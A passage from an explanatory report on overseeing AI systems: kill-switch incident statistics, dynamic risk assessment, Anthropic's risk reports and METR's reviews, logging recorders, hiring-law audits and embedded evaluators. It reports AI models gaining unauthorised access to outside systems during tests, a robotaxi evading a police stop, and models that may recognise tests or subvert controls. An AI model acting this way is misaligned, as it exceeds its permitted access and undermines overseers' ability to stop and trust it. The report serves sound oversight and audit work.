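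Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 incidents, somebody had a means of stopping the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority for it and 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. American courts used its scores for years in bail and sentencing decisions despite documented inaccuracy and racial disparities. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it.

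The balance was very different for physical harms and for agents:

| Group of incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Agents, whatever the harm | 5 | 30 | 14% |

(The agents in the last row also appear in the rows above.)

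This is a good reason to require working stops in agents and physical machines, where a new legal power might be unusable without them. But of the 30 agents that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents, so this is weak evidence about systems like Replit's. Perez found even fewer cases of shutdown resistance, two among the 1,213 incidents. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

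### How far to trust the counts

The database contains only reported harms and near misses, so, like the Tesla crash figures, it tends to leave out the successes. The study therefore can't give the failure rate of kill switches.

The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents, and on whether a stop had been feasible in about 60%. Many of those matches could be chance, since "no stop" was by far the most common answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Perez also re-examined 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and reclassified 5. The main result is still fairly robust. Of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically and that were not later corrected, 83% had no stop.

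The finding about missing authority is less secure. Perez's rules automatically classed harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as lacking legal authority, because the main gap was a duty to remove the material. These cases could equally be classed as missing technology, since platforms can't reliably screen out such content in advance. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority. Excluding those 331 cases would lower the share missing authority from 80% to 58%, and counting them all as missing technology would lower it to 28%. Perez tests a milder change that affects only the 78 cases the rule settled after the models disagreed, and the share stays at 68% or more.

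The opposite result for agents and physical harms probably depends less on this rule, because deepfakes and similar content mostly cause other kinds of harm. It is weaker in another way, because the models' labels matched less often for how autonomous a system was than for what had stopped it, and Perez had not planned this breakdown before seeing the data.

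## Risk reports and outside audits: reassessing and inspecting systems in use

After staff halt a faulty system, they have to work out whether they misjudged its risk. Dynamic risk assessment means revising the risk estimate whenever something important changes. It requires records of what the system did. Ideally, outsiders also check the estimate, because the people who make it often want to keep the system running. Some AI companies now publish repeated risk assessments and let outside evaluators into their offices, but they can still withhold much of the evidence from the public.

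### A risk register with triggers

A risk register lists possible harms, how likely and serious each one is, the safeguards against it, and the person responsible. To make the assessment dynamic, an organisation also decides in advance what will trigger a review. For the hospital's office agent, which sends test results to patients, the triggers might be:

| Trigger | Example | What the hospital reassesses |
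|---|---|---|
| New data | The hospital takes over another hospital's records, and more patients share a name | How often results go to the wrong person |
| New use | The agent starts to send HIV test results | How much harm one mistake does |
| New capability | An update lets the agent look up addresses by itself | Which mistakes are possible at all |
| Near miss | A nurse happens to cancel a misdirected message before it leaves | Whether the safeguards would have caught it without luck |

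A fixed date, such as every six months, is a useful backstop for changes that nobody notices.

Suppose the hospital expects 1 harmful error in 10,000 messages before launch. It can treat this estimate as if it had already seen 1 error in 10,000 messages, and add real experience to it:

revised rate = (prior errors + new errors) / (prior uses + new uses)

The agent then makes 6 harmful errors in 20,000 messages. The revised rate is 7 in 30,000, or 2.3 per 10,000. The hospital had set its review threshold at 2 per 10,000, so it reviews the agent.

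The evidence that the agent exceeds the threshold is still weak. Under the usual statistical assumptions for rare errors, there is about a 61% chance that its true error rate is above 2 per 10,000. That justifies a review but perhaps not permanent withdrawal.

The answer also depends on how much weight the first estimate gets. If the hospital had given it as much weight as 100,000 messages, the revised rate would be 16 in 120,000, or 1.3 per 10,000. Nobody would review the agent, even though it had made three times as many errors as expected. A supplier's confidence before launch can hide a problem, so the first estimate should carry little weight unless it comes from real use.

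At 50,000 messages a month, the revised rate implies about 12 misdirected results. The hospital could make these errors rarer by checking each recipient against the patient's record. It could make each error less harmful by sending only a notice that a result is ready, which the patient has to log in to read. It could also limit the damage afterwards with a procedure for recalling messages and phoning the people affected. After such a change, the hospital should start a new count, because the old errors came from a different system.

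### Anthropic's revised rating

Anthropic has repeatedly assessed the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) repeated the assessment with newer models.

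According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" in the previous report to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons got worse retroactively, because the earlier rating had relied on a safeguard that was partly missing. This is a good reason to reassess existing safeguards as well as new models.

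The argument about misalignment consists of eight claims. The most important are that the models probably lack strong abilities to cause harm covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would limit the damage. Anthropic considers it "likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knows about, but only "somewhat likely" if undetected misalignment pervaded the model, which is when the safeguards would matter most.

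An example with invented numbers shows why the claim about abilities matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has severe undetected misalignment, a 10% chance that it could then cause a catastrophe covertly, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. If each figure takes the previous ones into account, the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.2%. If a more capable model raises the 10% to 80%, the risk becomes 1.6%, eight times as high, although the model is no more likely to be misaligned.

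Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow. It also changed two of its risk thresholds between reports, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The changes may be justified, but readers have to check the thresholds before comparing the reports' conclusions.

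### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

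After reading the internal version of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples missing from the public version. Readers of the public version could therefore have been too reassured. The review was fairly light because it relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes, none of them to the conclusions. The company doesn't appear to have published a separate reply to the criticism.

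An earlier exchange had a clearer effect. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument drew on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so outside review can at least improve a risk report.

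In both cases METR accepted the rating but not the argument for it. This is worrying because the same weak methods might also produce a "low" rating for a dangerous model.

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities also goes out of date quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. At double the speed, models change as much in six months between risk reports as they previously did in a year. It is therefore better to review models when they gain new capabilities than on fixed dates.

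On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement about the threshold probably matters more than the agreement, because an early warning is supposed to prompt action while the risk is still low.

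### Black-box recorders

Assessors can revise an estimate only if they know what the system did. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. In 2022 they and two colleagues published a draft open standard for these recorders in social robots, such as companions and toys. The recorder stores time-stamped sensor readings, motor commands and the robot's decisions.

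For the hospital's deterioration tool, a useful record would contain the time, the patient's data, the model version, the risk score, what appeared on the screen and what the nurse did. Without the model version, investigators can't reproduce an old decision after an update. Lu and colleagues use a separate pattern to track versions, a registry of which component versions ran together. They also propose a "global-view auditor" for accidents that involve several systems, such as a collision between two automated cars, where each car's recorder has only part of the evidence.

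The log also has to resist tampering. One method gives every record a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the record's contents and the previous record's fingerprint. If somebody alters record 500, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match. A dishonest operator could recalculate them all, so the hospital would regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside body. This method can't reveal an event that the system never recorded.

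Storage is cheap. If the tool scores 300 patients every 15 minutes and each record takes 5 kilobytes, a year's log would fill about 53 gigabytes. Logging can also delay a system, and how much this matters depends on the system. If a system had to wait 50 milliseconds for each record to reach a secure store before acting, nobody in a hospital would notice, but a car at 100 km/h would travel 1.4 metres in that time. A car can save to its own memory first and copy the data later, provided that the memory survives a crash.

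Lu and colleagues list only one drawback for the recorder, privacy. It is a serious one because the log would duplicate much of every patient's medical record and track the nurses' work. The hospital could encrypt the log, delete routine records after a set period, and open the rest only when a safety officer and a patient representative both agree. If managers could browse the log freely, they might use it to judge staff, which would give staff a reason to avoid the tool.

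Legal requirements for logging are still quite general. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For most systems, the Act specifies what the logs should help people do, such as identify risks, but not their exact contents. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a more detailed standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970.

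### What auditors can see

| Access | What an auditor can learn | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone | How the system responds to chosen cases, for example whether changing only a patient's sex changes the score | Rare faults, and behaviour that differs outside tests |
| Logs | What the system did in real use, and how staff responded | Anything the system didn't record, and often the cause |
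| Inside access | How the company trained the model, what earlier versions did, and whether staff follow the safety procedures | Anything the company conceals or the auditor doesn't think to request |

Testing a system with queries is a poor way to rule out rare harm. If an auditor sends n queries and sees no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that harmful errors occur less than once in 10,000 uses, the auditor would need about 30,000 queries that resemble real use, with no failures.

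Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three more reasons why testing a finished model from outside isn't enough. The worst failures may happen inside the company, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the reasons are sound.

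Logs can fill some of these gaps, but someone has to read them properly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January.

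This is good evidence that an outside review can expose a problem before the reviewers start work. The record had existed for months, but the problem became apparent only when somebody had to assemble the record for an outsider.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to test a search method well. A method that catches only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. The reviewing model also came from the same family as the model under investigation, so it might fail to recognize the same problems.

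### New York City's hiring audits

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required outside audits of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing each group's selection rate by the highest one, as in the four-fifths rule.

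Unlike an ethical acceptance test, this audit has no pass mark, because the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit relies on publicity, so it works only if employers publish their results.

Few employers seem to publish the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the other employers may have been breaking the law, or it may not have applied to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. Neither the students nor a job applicant could tell from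 outside whether an employer was breaking the law or exempt. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because it doesn't clearly define which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor.

The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department responsible. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Rejected applicants seldom know that a tool was involved, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers comply.

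The law at least made some employers commission and publish audits they might otherwise have skipped. But the studies measured compliance, and nobody has shown that candidates now face less discrimination. According to the CSIRO catalogue, organisations may treat a system's ethics certificate as "set-once-and-forget". An annual audit has the same weakness if the employer updates its tool a month later.

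### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The leading AI companies, by contrast, have given some auditors far more access, though no law requires them to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

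A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements, on varying terms, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.

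| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed rules | A handful of models, selected tests, and many past transcripts |
| Publication | No company veto, but some redactions | Public reports, and a right to explain the limits of the work | Transluce controls the text, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

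Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see where it couldn't look.

These terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but that the pilot is much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the pilot doesn't meet the pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

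The restriction on internal-only models is probably the most important. If Apollo Research is right that the worst failures may happen long before release, the public won't hear Transluce's findings about the models that matter most. The full report will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority should read the findings.

### Independence and confidentiality

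Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish reasoned conclusions. The public has to trust the evaluators, so their independence is crucial.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff for the task, and its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners who work inside banks, but banks cannot dismiss their examiners.

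The objection about authority is the strongest. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's progress, only free use of the models, so money isn't the main concern. It faulted Anthropic's risk report in May and gained wider access in October, which suggests that criticism hasn't yet harmed METR. But Anthropic has never had to respond to a finding that would force it to withdraw a profitable model, and only a law or a binding contract could protect an evaluator's access after such a finding.

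Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to publish its evidence. In its study of Anthropic's progress, METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason has some merit on safety grounds alone, since faster competitors could make the risks worse. But withholding the information also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell which consideration decided a particular redaction.

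Risk reports can be published with less redaction than this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from cases the report identified, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature. An accountant checks figures against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If evaluators rely on private judgement, other researchers can't find their mistakes or develop better methods. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

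Cotra's argument is persuasive for test methods and summary results, which companies could usually publish without revealing how to build a model, but weaker for details that would help an attacker. Companies could reasonably publish the methods, list every important redaction and its effect on the conclusions, and give the full report to a body that can act on it. METR and Transluce already do parts of this, but there is no public authority that receives the full report. One is needed because a company's own board may be reluctant to act against the company.

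The US government has pushed more companies towards outside audits but hasn't required them. On 3 December 2026, its AI task force met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the underlying accord is nonbinding. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) adds that the companies set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

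The auditors will therefore start before the companies have agreed on the standards to audit against. New York's experience suggests this could be a problem, because employers there could comply on paper while nobody knew exactly what the law covered. The first contracts could avoid some of this problem by stating what the auditors may inspect, what they may publish, and on what grounds the company can dismiss them.
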